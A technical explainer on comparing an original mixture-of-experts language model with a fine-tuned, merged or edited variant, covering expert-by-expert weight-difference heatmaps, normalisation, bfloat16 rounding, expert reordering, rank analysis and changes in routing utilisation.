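# Mapping which experts a fine-tune or edit changed in a mixture-of-experts language model

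## What can change inside a mixture-of-experts model when it is fine-tuned or edited?

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts language model contains many small neural networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given word. Developers can therefore enlarge the model without increasing the computation per word by the same factor. The design is now common among the largest models. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 among the frontier models that use it.

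Developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) of many mixture-of-experts models. Anyone can download them, train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), merge it with a related model or overwrite a single fact, and then publish the result. Whoever receives the changed model can compare it with the original to see which experts differ. A heatmap usually shows the differences, with one row per layer and one column per expert. Reading the heatmap takes some knowledge of what an expert does inside a layer and what else in the layer can change.

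### One layer and its experts

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer updates it twice. An attention block first brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block, which is a small neural network, then works on each token separately. Each block adds its result to the hidden state, so that, in the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*,

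$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$ and the two $\Delta r$ terms are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward block. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size, using a few learned weights of its own.

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention block and replaces the single feed-forward block with $N$ experts and a router. The router is a small learned component, in most models a single matrix, that turns the hidden state into one score per expert. Under top-k routing only the $k$ highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer's output is

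$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state that reaches the experts, $S(x)$ is the set of $k$ selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the vector that expert $i$ computes from $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight, a positive number derived from the expert's score. The vector $y$ takes the place of $\Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$. The model selects experts separately for every token at every layer, so the same word can pass through different experts in different sentences. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, also warn against taking the name literally, because nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as code, and any role an expert has develops during training.

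Each expert is usually three matrices. Herbst and colleagues write it as

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where Swish is a smooth on-off function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Those three matrices are what people compare when they ask whether an expert's weights have changed.

Models differ in how they convert scores to routing weights. Mixtral 8x7B, introduced in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), applies a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive shares summing to one) to only the two selected scores. OLMoE, a fully open model introduced in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), applies the softmax to all 64 scores before selecting eight, so the selected weights sum to less than one.

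The router either selects an expert for a token or leaves it out, so a small change in score can have a large effect. For example, if the three highest-scoring experts in a Mixtral-style layer score 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0, the first two run, with routing weights 0.71 and 0.29. If the third expert's score rises from 1.0 to 1.2, it takes second place with a weight of 0.31 and the expert it displaces contributes nothing to that token, even though no expert's matrices have changed.

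DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) has two further parts that matter for mapping, a shared expert and a bias for each routed expert. The shared expert processes every token regardless of the router, and the model adds its output to the sum without a routing weight. The bias is a single number that the model adds to an expert's score when it picks the top $k$, but not when it computes the routing weight. Training lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones. Some models have no shared expert, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives Qwen3 as an example.

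### The size of the grid

| Model | Layers with experts | Routed experts per layer | Active per token in each layer | Routed experts in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 256 | 8 | 14,848 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 23,424 |

The Qwen3 figures come from Qwen (2025). The R1 figures are those of DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the V3 base (*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). V3 has 61 layers, but the first three have ordinary feed-forward blocks, so the map has 58 rows.

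Each cell of such a grid summarises all the weights of one expert in a single colour. An expert in Mixtral has about 176 million weights, in three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, and one in R1 has about 44 million. In R1, each token passes through only 464 of the 14,848 routed experts, about 3 per cent, so a short test text can miss an expert altogether.

In the V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) put experts in every layer, but in the first three layers a fixed hash function picks them from the token's identity, without learned scores. Fine-tuning therefore cannot change which experts run in those layers on a given text, although it can still change the experts themselves.

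### What each kind of modification does to the weights

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new examples and can change every weight. Li points out that a token produces a training signal only for the experts that processed it. A narrow set of examples therefore trains some experts heavily and others hardly at all. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, usually slightly changes even the experts that processed no tokens.

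LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to chosen matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A low-rank update replaces an original matrix $W$ with $W + \alpha BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$ but can act along at most $r$ directions, so it needs few trainable numbers. Whoever runs the training can apply these updates to attention, the experts, the router or some combination. After training, they can add $\alpha BA$ to $W$ and publish what looks like an ordinary model.

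A low-rank change to an expert need not have a low-rank effect. Li and colleagues show why with a rank-one update to the up-projection, $\Delta W_{\text{up}} = ab^{\top}$, which changes the expert's output by

$$(b^{\top}x)\;W_{\text{down}}\,\text{Diag}(a)\,\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$$

The last factor depends on $x$, so the change points in different directions for different tokens. They measured this on Qwen3-30B-A3B after fine-tuning it for mathematics. With synthetic inputs, rank-one updates inside the experts spread the change in a layer's output over about 64 directions on average, compared with about 16 for rank-two adapters attached beside the experts.

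Adapters of that second type run in parallel with an expert, or with the whole block of experts, and add their output to its output. They leave every original expert matrix unchanged, so comparing only those matrices would reveal no changes.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more fine-tunes by arithmetic, most simply by averaging them, without any training. It makes sense only when the fine-tunes start from the same original model, since otherwise an expert in one has no connection to the same-numbered expert in another. An equal average of two fine-tunes keeps each one's changes at half strength, so an expert that only one of them changed ends up halfway between its original and fine-tuned weights. Where both changed the same expert, the changes may reinforce each other or partly cancel.

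A knowledge edit has the narrowest target, a single fact such as who holds an office. The editing method computes a small, usually low-rank update to feed-forward weights in one or a few layers, so that the model completes the relevant prompt with the new answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the method must also select which experts to update.

Publishers may also change a model's numerical precision. ElKady and colleagues, for example, stored the frozen weights of a 48-layer Qwen model in 4 bits so that LoRA training would fit in memory. Such rounding shifts almost every weight slightly before training begins.

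Any of these operations can land on parts that have no cell in the grid of routed experts:

- Shared experts, where a design has them, see every token, so a change there reaches every answer. A map needs a separate column for them.
- The router holds one set of numbers per expert, plus the bias in DeepSeek's design. Changing it alters which tokens an expert receives and how much its output counts.
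- Attention supplies much of what the experts work on. Altered attention weights change the input to the experts in the same layer and in all later ones.
- Normalisation has few weights, but they rescale the hidden state for everything downstream.

### Weights, use and contribution

For one token, expert $i$ in the original model contributes $g_i(x)E_i(x)$ to the layer's output. For the same token in the same text, the modified model computes $g'_i(x')E'_i(x')$. Here $E'_i$ differs from $E_i$ when the modification changed the expert's own matrices, $g'_i$ differs from $g_i$ when it changed the router, and $x'$ differs from $x$ when it changed anything earlier in the computation, including attention, normalisation and the experts of lower layers.

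Calling an expert "touched" by a fine-tune can mean three things. The first is that its weights differ, and a weight map colours each cell by the size of that difference. The second is that its utilisation differs, meaning the router sends it a larger or smaller share of the tokens on the same text. A routing map colours each cell by how much utilisation changed. The third is that the expert's contribution to the answer differs. Neither map measures this, so establishing it requires intervening in the model.

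In an experiment by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning changed the behaviour of mixture-of-experts models even when it left their experts' weights unchanged. They applied LoRA to Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B, for mathematics and for classifying users' intentions, and varied which parts could learn. When only attention could learn, the models lost an average of 10.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 7.9 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When they trained a single shared adapter running beside the experts, the losses were 3.3 and 3.6 points. A map of changes to the experts' weights would have been blank in both settings. It would have shown changes only when they put rank-one updates into the experts' own matrices, and that did less harm, with MMLU-Pro rising by 0.8 points and IFEval falling by 1.4. The benchmark scores don't show how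 much of the loss from attention-only training came through experts receiving different hidden states and how much came directly from attention, so the role of routing remains open.

Muennighoff and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned OLMoE on instructions and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without freezing its weights, and found that the distribution of tokens over experts stayed about the same. Their measure of unevenness in expert load went from 12.22 to 12.16 on the instruction data, though it rose from 13.85 to 14.85 on code from GitHub.

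An expert can also be used without contributing much. Herbst and colleagues observe that a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero, so they rank an expert's activity by the length of what it adds to the hidden state, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, rather than by how often or how strongly the router selects it. Even a long vector may not change the final wording, since later layers can fail to use it or cancel it out.

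### What an auditor wants from the map

Someone who downloads a variant has its weights and the publisher's description, which may be honest but incomplete. If the description reads "LoRA on the attention matrices, for coding", the experts and the router should match the original exactly, and any coloured cell in a map of their weight changes needs an explanation. A weight map is close to ideal for this check because it requires no test prompts and no guess about what the publisher might have done.

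The map can also narrow down which experts to test, though it is less reliable for this. Switching off each of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B in turn and collecting answers to 200 prompts would produce more than 1.2 million answers. A map that marks a few dozen experts as heavily changed cuts that to a manageable number, provided that the cause of the new behaviour lies among them, which it would not if only the attention weights had changed. The router's choices, which anyone running the model can read for any prompt, can also suggest where to look. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) uses this approach because a change in the type of prompt may change which experts the router selects.

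Most of the safety studies test refusal, in which the model declines a harmful request. Refusal is easy to measure, because a researcher can send the same harmful requests to both versions of a model and compare the share that each declines. It is also largely a product of fine-tuning, so it is a natural behaviour to compare between versions. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that look dangerous, OLMoE scored 59.7 before instruction tuning, 84.1 after it, and 82.6 after preference tuning. The same fine-tuning left the overall distribution of tokens over experts roughly unchanged. That distribution is averaged over a large body of text, which could hide a shift confined to harmful requests, so routing may still have contributed to the new refusals. But an auditor who looked only at overall expert use would have seen little sign of a large change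 in safety behaviour.

Refusal is only part of safety, and a model that refuses every request on a list may still behave badly elsewhere. Locating a behaviour in particular experts also helps people who want to defeat it, a risk Herbst and colleagues raise about their own method. They advise treating any description of an expert's role as provisional until someone has tested it by switching the expert off and trying unfamiliar prompts.

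## How are the weights of two versions compared expert by expert?

Making a weight map requires only the published files of the two versions. An analyst subtracts one version's weights from the other's, expert by expert, and colours a grid by the size of the difference. A careless comparison can mark unchanged experts as changed or miss experts that training did change, usually because the two versions store their numbers differently.

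### From weight files to a grid

A published model is a collection of named tensors, which are blocks of numbers (a matrix is a two-dimensional tensor). In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) counted 91,991 tensors in DeepSeek-V3. Each of the model's 14,848 routed experts has three matrices, for a total of 44,544.

The analyst starts by pairing each tensor with the tensor of the same name in the other version. In Qwen3's files, a name such as `layers.{l}.mlp.experts.{j}.down_proj.weight` gives the layer, the expert's number and which of its three matrices the tensor holds. But training software often repacks and renames these tensors. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, a documentation page for the training framework VeOmni, lists several layouts within the Qwen family. Qwen3 has a separate tensor for every expert matrix. Qwen3.5 has one tensor for all the down-projections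 in a layer and another for all the gate and up matrices, joined together. Qwen3-VL packs its experts the same way but with rows and columns swapped. VeOmni also saves a fine-tuned Qwen3 in its own packed layout, so a comparison by name alone would find none of the original's expert tensors in the fine-tune.

Transformers, a widely used library for loading open models, packs and renames Mixtral's experts as it loads them. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* explains how to reverse each step. It is safest to convert both versions to one tensor per expert matrix before pairing the tensors. An unpaired tensor is then a sign that the conversion is unfinished or that someone added or removed a part of the model.

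With the matrices paired, the analyst subtracts them and takes the Frobenius norm of the difference: square every entry, add the squares, and take the square root. Dividing by the norm of the original gives the relative difference for expert $i$ in layer $l$,

$$d_{l,i} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_m \lVert W'_m - W_m \rVert_F^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_m \lVert W_m \rVert_F^2}}$$

where $m$ runs over the expert's gate, up and down matrices, $W_m$ is a matrix in the original model and $W'_m$ the same matrix in the changed one. A value of 0 means that the two experts are identical, and 0.03 means that the change is 3 per cent of the expert's own size. The number goes into row $l$, column $i$ of the grid.

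Weights outside the routed experts need separate panels. The router matrix has one row per expert, so its panel can have the same shape as the expert grid, with one cell per router row. DeepSeek's routing biases can fill another panel of that shape. Each shared expert takes one column, as does each attention matrix.

### Dividing by the right norm

Suppose a layer has four experts, with these norms before and after a fine-tune:

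| Expert | Norm of original | Norm of difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| B | 10 | 0.30 | 3% |
| C | 5 | 0.15 | 3% |
| D | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A map of absolute differences puts B first and gives C half B's value. A map of relative differences gives B and C the same colour, because C started out half as large. The relative map is better for finding experts that training changed a lot relative to their size. The absolute map is also useful, because the model adds each expert's output to the hidden state without rescaling it to a common length, so a large change to a large expert can move that sum further. An analyst who publishes only one map should state which it is.

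The norm in the denominator also has to be that of the single expert. Suppose a layer packs 128 experts of equal norm $n$ into one tensor, and a fine-tune changes one of them by 10 per cent. Squares add, so the norm of the whole tensor is $n\sqrt{128}$, or about $11.3n$, while the norm of the difference is $0.1n$. The relative change in the whole tensor is $0.1/11.3$, about 0.9 per cent, which is the same as if every expert had changed by 0.9 per cent. In a layer with 384 experts, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would be 0.5 per cent. A script that compares whole tensors without splitting them into experts will therefore miss a concentrated edit. Equal norms are a fair assumption here, since *PuzzleMoE* (2025), a paper on compressing mixture-of-experts models, plotted the gate matrices of Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE and found the same spread of weights in all the experts of a layer.

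### Differences that come from a LoRA adapter

When a publisher releases a LoRA adapter as a separate file, the analyst can compute the difference without subtraction as $\Delta W = sBA$, where $B$ and $A$ are the two small matrices in the file and $s$ is the scale. *LoRA*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, gives the scale as $\alpha/r$ in the standard method and $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ in rank-stabilised LoRA. At rank 32 with $\alpha = 64$, these scales are 2 and 11.3, so using the wrong one misstates every cell by a factor of more than five. The library also lets users set a different rank and $\alpha$ for each layer, in which case using one scale for the whole map would distort the comparison between rows.

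The norm does not require building the full product, because

$$\lVert BA \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((B^{\top}B)(AA^{\top})\big)$$

and both factors on the right have only $r$ rows and $r$ columns. For a Mixtral expert matrix, that replaces a product with 58.7 million entries by two 32-by-32 matrices. By default $B$ starts at zero, so an adapter that never received a training signal gives a difference of exactly zero.

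The shortcut fails for some variants of LoRA. OLoRA and LoRA-GA alter the original weights before training begins, so $sBA$ is no longer the whole difference from the published original. The adapter file may also omit some changes. According to NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, part of the documentation for its Megatron Bridge training software, the router's biases keep updating during LoRA training even when the router's weights are frozen, and an adapter exported in Hugging Face's format does not contain them. A comparison based on that file would therefore miss any changes to the biases.

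### What rounding hides and what it adds

Developers usually publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It stores seven binary digits after the leading one, so between any two neighbouring powers of two it has only 128 evenly spaced values. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$ the spacing is

$$u = 2^{e-7}, \qquad \frac{|w|}{256} < u \le \frac{|w|}{128}$$

which is between 0.39 and 0.78 per cent of the weight. A published weight already sits on one of these values. If training moves it by less than half the spacing, saving in bfloat16 rounds it back to where it was. The smallest change that survives is therefore between 0.2 and 0.39 per cent of the weight, depending on where the weight lies between its two powers of two. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, derive the same bounds.

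For a weight of 0.01, half the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values is about 0.00003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes training at a learning rate of 0.000003, where a typical step moves a weight by about the same amount as the learning rate. The stored weight would change only after about ten such steps in the same direction. Training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates add up, but a bfloat16 release loses any accumulated change that has not crossed a rounding boundary.

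This matters most for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, because its steps are typically so small. *AuroraRL* (2026) compared successive checkpoints of Qwen3-8B and found that only 1.27 per cent of the weights that had changed in 32 bits still differed in bfloat16. Over a whole training run, more of the changes become large enough to appear in bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues compared finished models with their starting points and found that reinforcement learning had left between 36 and 92 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) had mostly left between 0.6 and 19 per cent unchanged. The 92 per cent came from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on mathematics, the only mixture-of-experts model on their list. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which supports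 their view that many of the unchanged weights had received updates too small to store.

An auditor's weight map has to use the file that people actually run, because the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of a model can behave differently. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained Qwen3 models with 32-bit weights and used a bfloat16 copy to generate the training answers. In some runs, the saved 32-bit model scored 12 to 50 points below its bfloat16 copy.

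Rounding can also make an unchanged expert look changed. If the original is available in 32 bits and the variant in bfloat16, almost every weight differs slightly. The rounding error is spread evenly over half a step in either direction, so its typical size is $u/\sqrt{12}$, which gives a relative difference of roughly 0.15 per cent for an expert as a whole. Experts A and D in the table above, at 0.2 per cent, would barely stand out from it. A genuine change can be just as small. If 8.3 per cent of an expert's weights each moved by one bfloat16 step, as the 92 per cent figure would suggest for a typical expert in that Qwen3 model, the relative difference would also be about 0.15 per cent. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning moved the weights of the Olmo 3 models it studied by about one representable step.

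To tell rounding from training, the analyst can convert both versions to bfloat16 by the same rule before subtracting, so that an untouched expert gives exactly zero. The analyst can also record both the norm and the share of entries that differ, since rounding a 32-bit model changes nearly all of them, while the training run above changed about one in twelve. When counting those entries, earlier work treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues point out that this rule treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although about 134 bfloat16 steps lie between them. They use a tolerance of one part in a thousand of the weight's own size, which for two bfloat16 values is the same as checking whether the stored bits are identical.

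When a merged model averages an original with a fine-tune, any weight that differs between them by one bfloat16 step lands exactly halfway between two representable values. Saving the average in bfloat16 rounds it to either the original weight or the fine-tuned one. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* found a closely related problem, in which rounding measurably distorted the combined update, and therefore stores its combined models in 32 bits.

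Coarser formats add more error. Suppose a publisher rounds an expert's weights to an even grid that reaches four standard deviations either side of zero. With 8 bits, the grid has 256 levels and the rounding error is about 0.9 per cent of the expert's norm. With 4 bits, it has 16 levels and the error is about 15 per cent, five times the change to expert B. Practical schemes reduce the error somewhat by fitting the grid to small blocks of weights, but it would still hide the changes made by most fine-tunes. Decoding the stored integers back into ordinary numbers, as Hugging Face's loader does, makes the subtraction possible but doesn't remove the error. If the publisher names the quantisation method, the analyst can apply it to the original too and compare the two quantised versions.

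### Experts in a different order

The subtraction assumes that experts with the same number in the two versions correspond. Fine-tuning and LoRA keep the numbering, but the numbering itself is arbitrary. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that, with a softmax router, shuffling a layer's experts together with their router rows leaves the layer's output unchanged. Adding the same vector to every row of such a router also leaves the output unchanged, because every expert's score changes by the same amount.

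If a publisher reorders the experts, deliberately or through a conversion script, the map will show large changes even though the model behaves exactly as before. Two unrelated experts with equal norms and weights centred on zero differ by about $\sqrt{2}$ times the norm of either. A layer full of cells near 140 per cent is therefore a sign of reordering, since ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes weights that much.

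The remedy is to match the experts before subtracting their weights. Tran and colleagues match them in two ways. One compares router rows, after subtracting the average row from each to cancel any common shift. The other compares the Gram matrices of the experts' weights (products such as $A^{\top}A$), which stay the same when someone re-orders the neurons inside an expert. Both methods produce a table of distances between every expert in one version and every expert in the other, and a standard algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. A further step lines up the neurons within each pair. They tested this on small image models with four experts, trained separately from different random starting points. Both methods picked one of the better of the 24 possible orderings, though often not the best. Undoing a shuffle should be much easier, because each expert still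 has a nearly identical counterpart in the other version.

Even when the expert numbering is intact, a harmless common shift can appear in the router panel as a change to every expert. Centring the rows of both softmax routers before subtracting them prevents this.

### What the rank of a difference adds

The Frobenius norm compresses a difference of millions of entries into one number, so changes of very different kinds can share a colour. The singular value decomposition separates them. It writes the difference as a sum of simple pieces,

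$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2$$

where each piece responds to one direction of input, $v_j$, and pushes the output along one direction, $u_j$, with strength $\sigma_j$. The rank is the number of pieces whose strength is not zero.

A difference of norm 0.30 might consist of a single piece of strength 0.30 or of a hundred pieces of strength 0.03 each. For an input of length 1 along the most sensitive direction, the single piece changes the output by 0.30 and the hundred pieces change it by only 0.03. A knowledge edit tends to resemble the single piece, with a strong effect on the prompts it targets and almost none on others. Two cells can have the same colour despite this difference, but printing the largest strength $\sigma_j$ beside the norm makes it visible.

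The rank of the weight difference also gives evidence about how the model was trained. A merged LoRA adapter of rank 16 leaves a difference of rank at most 16, while full fine-tuning generally leaves one of full rank. Rounding erases the smallest changes, so a merged adapter appears as a few large singular values followed by a long tail of small ones, which may not give an exact count.

Zhu and colleagues compared weight changes with the main directions of the original matrix, the ones with the largest singular values. Supervised fine-tuning tended to alter and rotate those directions, whereas reinforcement learning mostly left them alone and changed weights elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the down-projection of one feed-forward block, the sets of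 changed weights overlapped by 0.585 on average (1 would mean identical sets), against 0.453 for randomly placed sets. Some of the pattern therefore comes from the starting model, whatever the task. That model had no experts, so the result does not show that fine-tunes favour the same experts, but it suggests that similar maps may not mean two fine-tunes had a shared purpose.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with rank-one and rank-two updates, then compared the experts' outputs rather than only their weights. At all 6,144 expert positions, they fed in 768 artificial inputs, scaled to a realistic size, and measured how each expert's output had changed relative to the main directions of its original down-projection. Like a weight comparison, this test needs no text, but it also accounts for how the expert's three matrices combine, which a norm over the three weight differences does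 not.

### The recipe decides which cells can change

Before interpreting a pattern of changes, an auditor should work out which patterns the training recipe allowed. An expert that no training token reached has a gradient of zero. Such experts are rare when the text is broad. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded the routing of 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code in a 35-billion-parameter model, and found that most layers had no unused expert and none had more than one. A few hundred training examples on a single subject could easily miss more experts.

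Among experts that receive tokens, the size of the weight change is a poor guide to how many tokens each one received. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A typical step is therefore about the size of the learning rate whether the gradients are large or small, so an expert with small gradients can change nearly as much as one with large gradients.

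How much weight decay changes the idle experts depends on the training settings. In AdamW, the common form of Adam with decay, each step multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay setting. Gao and Gao train with $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, so 150 steps shrink the weights by 0.00015 per cent, which is too little for bfloat16 to record. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and the same $\lambda$, a thousand steps would shrink them by 0.1 per cent, which would appear in a 32-bit comparison as a faint tint over the whole grid. Decay on its own is easy to recognise because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so every idle expert has the same relative difference. Some training software skips any matrix that received no gradient in a step, and an idle expert's difference then stays at zero.

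Frozen parts also show zero change, and software defaults can freeze parts that the user meant to train. Hugging Face warns that many mixture-of-experts models in its library hold their experts as raw parameters, which LoRA ignores unless the user names them. A publisher may therefore believe that an adapter covered the experts when it covered only attention. By default, NVIDIA's software trains one shared adapter for all the experts in a layer, so every expert receives the same change, even one that processed no training tokens. The layer's whole row would be nearly uniform in colour, and a reader could wrongly conclude that every expert in it had processed training tokens.

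Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELLoRA*, choose which experts to change before fine-tuning. They run a short warm-up on a random tenth of the training data and count how many tokens each expert processes. They then attach LoRA adapters to the $k$ busiest experts in each layer, the router and attention, and freeze everything else. They chose $k = 8$ for OLMoE and $k = 2$ for Mixtral, matching the number of experts that process each token in those models. For DeepSeekMoE, which has shared experts and did better with more adapted experts, they chose $k = 12$. Comparing OLMoE's weights before and after fine-tuning therefore shows changes in exactly 128 of its 1,024 experts, eight in each layer.

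With this method, OLMoE scored 29.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 26.4 for LoRA on all experts, with under a sixth of the trainable weights. After training on safety examples, it refused 99.1 per cent of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, against 98.8 for ordinary LoRA. But the coloured cells in such a map show the experts that Wei and colleagues selected before the main training began. The selection depends partly on the sample. The warm-up found 87.5 per cent of the experts that would have been selected using the full dataset, so about 16 of the 128 cells would have been elsewhere.

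Their control experiments are more useful to an auditor than the headline result. They repeated the mathematics training with adapters on the eight least-used experts per layer, and then on eight chosen at random:

| Experts allowed to change | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 64 per layer | 26.4% |
| 8 busiest per layer | 29.5% |
| 8 random per layer | 27.1% |
| 8 least used per layer | 25.9% |

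Ordinary LoRA varied by about one point between runs, so training the least-used experts worked about as well as training all 64. The maps for the busiest and the least-used experts would have no coloured cells in common. Every row of this table also includes trained router and attention adapters, which probably account for much of the accuracy. When Wei and colleagues removed both and trained only the busiest experts, accuracy fell to 26.5 per cent, which is another reason to draw the router and attention panels.

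### Drawing the grid

Wei and colleagues also drew heatmaps of the original models, and their layout suits a weight map. Each task has its own panel, with layers as rows and expert numbers as columns, and boxes mark the $k$ highest values in each row. The colours show expert utilisation, so a weight map in the same layout needs a clear label.

When the cells hold weight differences, every row still gets $k$ boxes, even if all its experts differ by 0.15 per cent and the ranking is rounding noise. A separate colour scale for each layer has the same problem, since every row then has a darkest cell. One scale for the whole model avoids this, but a single expert at 15 per cent can push all the cells at 1 per cent to the pale end, where they look untouched. A logarithmic scale shared by the whole model solves both problems. Cells that are exactly zero need a separate colour because zero has no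 logarithm, and this colour also distinguishes a frozen expert from one that moved very slightly.

Attention matrices, routers and experts differ in size and in typical weight magnitude, so a shared relative scale is the most defensible way to compare them across panels. Shared experts are better shown outside the grid of routed experts, because a reader would mistake an extra column there for one more of the 256.

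### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 compared

In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges and colleagues at the German company TNG compared two DeepSeek models this way, each with 671 billion weights. One was the reasoning model R1, and the other was V3-0324, an update of the V3 chat model. They plotted routed experts, shared experts and attention in separate panels, with the 61 layers on the vertical axis.

Their measure is the Frobenius norm of the difference divided by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change per weight, regardless of how large the weights were. It ranks tensors of the same shape in the same order as an absolute map does, so in the four-expert example it would put B above C. It can fairly compare tensors of different sizes, but it does not show what fraction of an expert has changed.

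The routed experts differed fairly evenly through the model, with distinct patterns in the first and last layers. In the shared experts, the gate matrices were almost identical in the early layers and very different in the last ones, and attention showed similar effects. To find which parts differed most, Klagges and colleagues raised a threshold and noted which tensors still exceeded it. The paper gives the thresholds without units, but thousandths would fit the differences it plots. At 1.5, most attention and routed-expert tensors still exceeded the threshold. At 2.5, most shared-expert tensors no longer did, and at higher thresholds the attention tensors also fell below, leaving only the most divergent routed experts.

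R1 and V3-0324 both descend from V3, so each cell in the maps holds R1's change from V3 minus V3-0324's change from V3. A strong colour could come from either change. Subtracting V3 from each model separately would separate the two changes.

Klagges and colleagues then tested whether the largest differences mattered by merging the two models in varying proportions. When they merged only the tensors whose difference exceeded a threshold, in equal shares, the average score on a mathematics competition and a conversation benchmark held steady up to a threshold of about 3. It fell at higher thresholds, which excluded more of R1's routed experts. In another merge, they took all 14,848 routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the router, attention and shared experts, from V3-0324. The resulting model, named R1T-Chimera, scored at about R1's level while producing about 40 per cent fewer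 output tokens.

That is good evidence that the routed experts carry much of the difference in reasoning between R1 and V3-0324. The shorter answers suggest that R1's long-windedness comes partly from the router, attention or shared experts. The paper does not report the reverse merge, which would combine V3-0324's routed experts with the rest of R1 and show how much reasoning R1's other parts can supply on their own. It also does not measure refusal or narrow down which of the routed experts matter.

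The merges also show that a small difference in weights can accompany a large change in behaviour. R1 ends its written reasoning with a closing marker, which V3-0324 never produces. Klagges and colleagues forced every answer to begin with the opening marker and counted how often the closing one appeared. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced it, and those with a smaller share generally did not. The same switch occurred when they merged only the routed experts. Measured against V3-0324, a merge with an R1 share of 0.51 would have cell values only about 4 per cent larger than one with a share of 0.49, which is too small a difference to see on a colour scale.

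## How is a change in the use of experts measured?

To measure a change in how a model uses its experts, an analyst runs the same text through the original and the changed model and records which experts the router selects for every token in every layer. This takes more work than a weight map, which needs only the published files. It is most useful when a publisher has fine-tuned only the attention weights, because the experts' weights are then identical in the two versions but the router can still send many tokens to different experts.

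### From selections to a map

Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, compute expert utilisation over a text of $T$ tokens as

$$u_{l,i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[i \in S_l(t)\big]$$

where $S_l(t)$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$ in layer $l$, and the bracket counts 1 if expert $i$ is in that set and 0 if it is not. The values for all experts form the utilisation matrix, with one row per layer and one column per expert. Because the router selects exactly $k$ experts for each token, every row adds up to $k$. An expert with an average load therefore has a utilisation of $k/N$, which is 25 per cent in Mixtral, 12.5 per cent in OLMoE and about 3 per cent in DeepSeek-R1.

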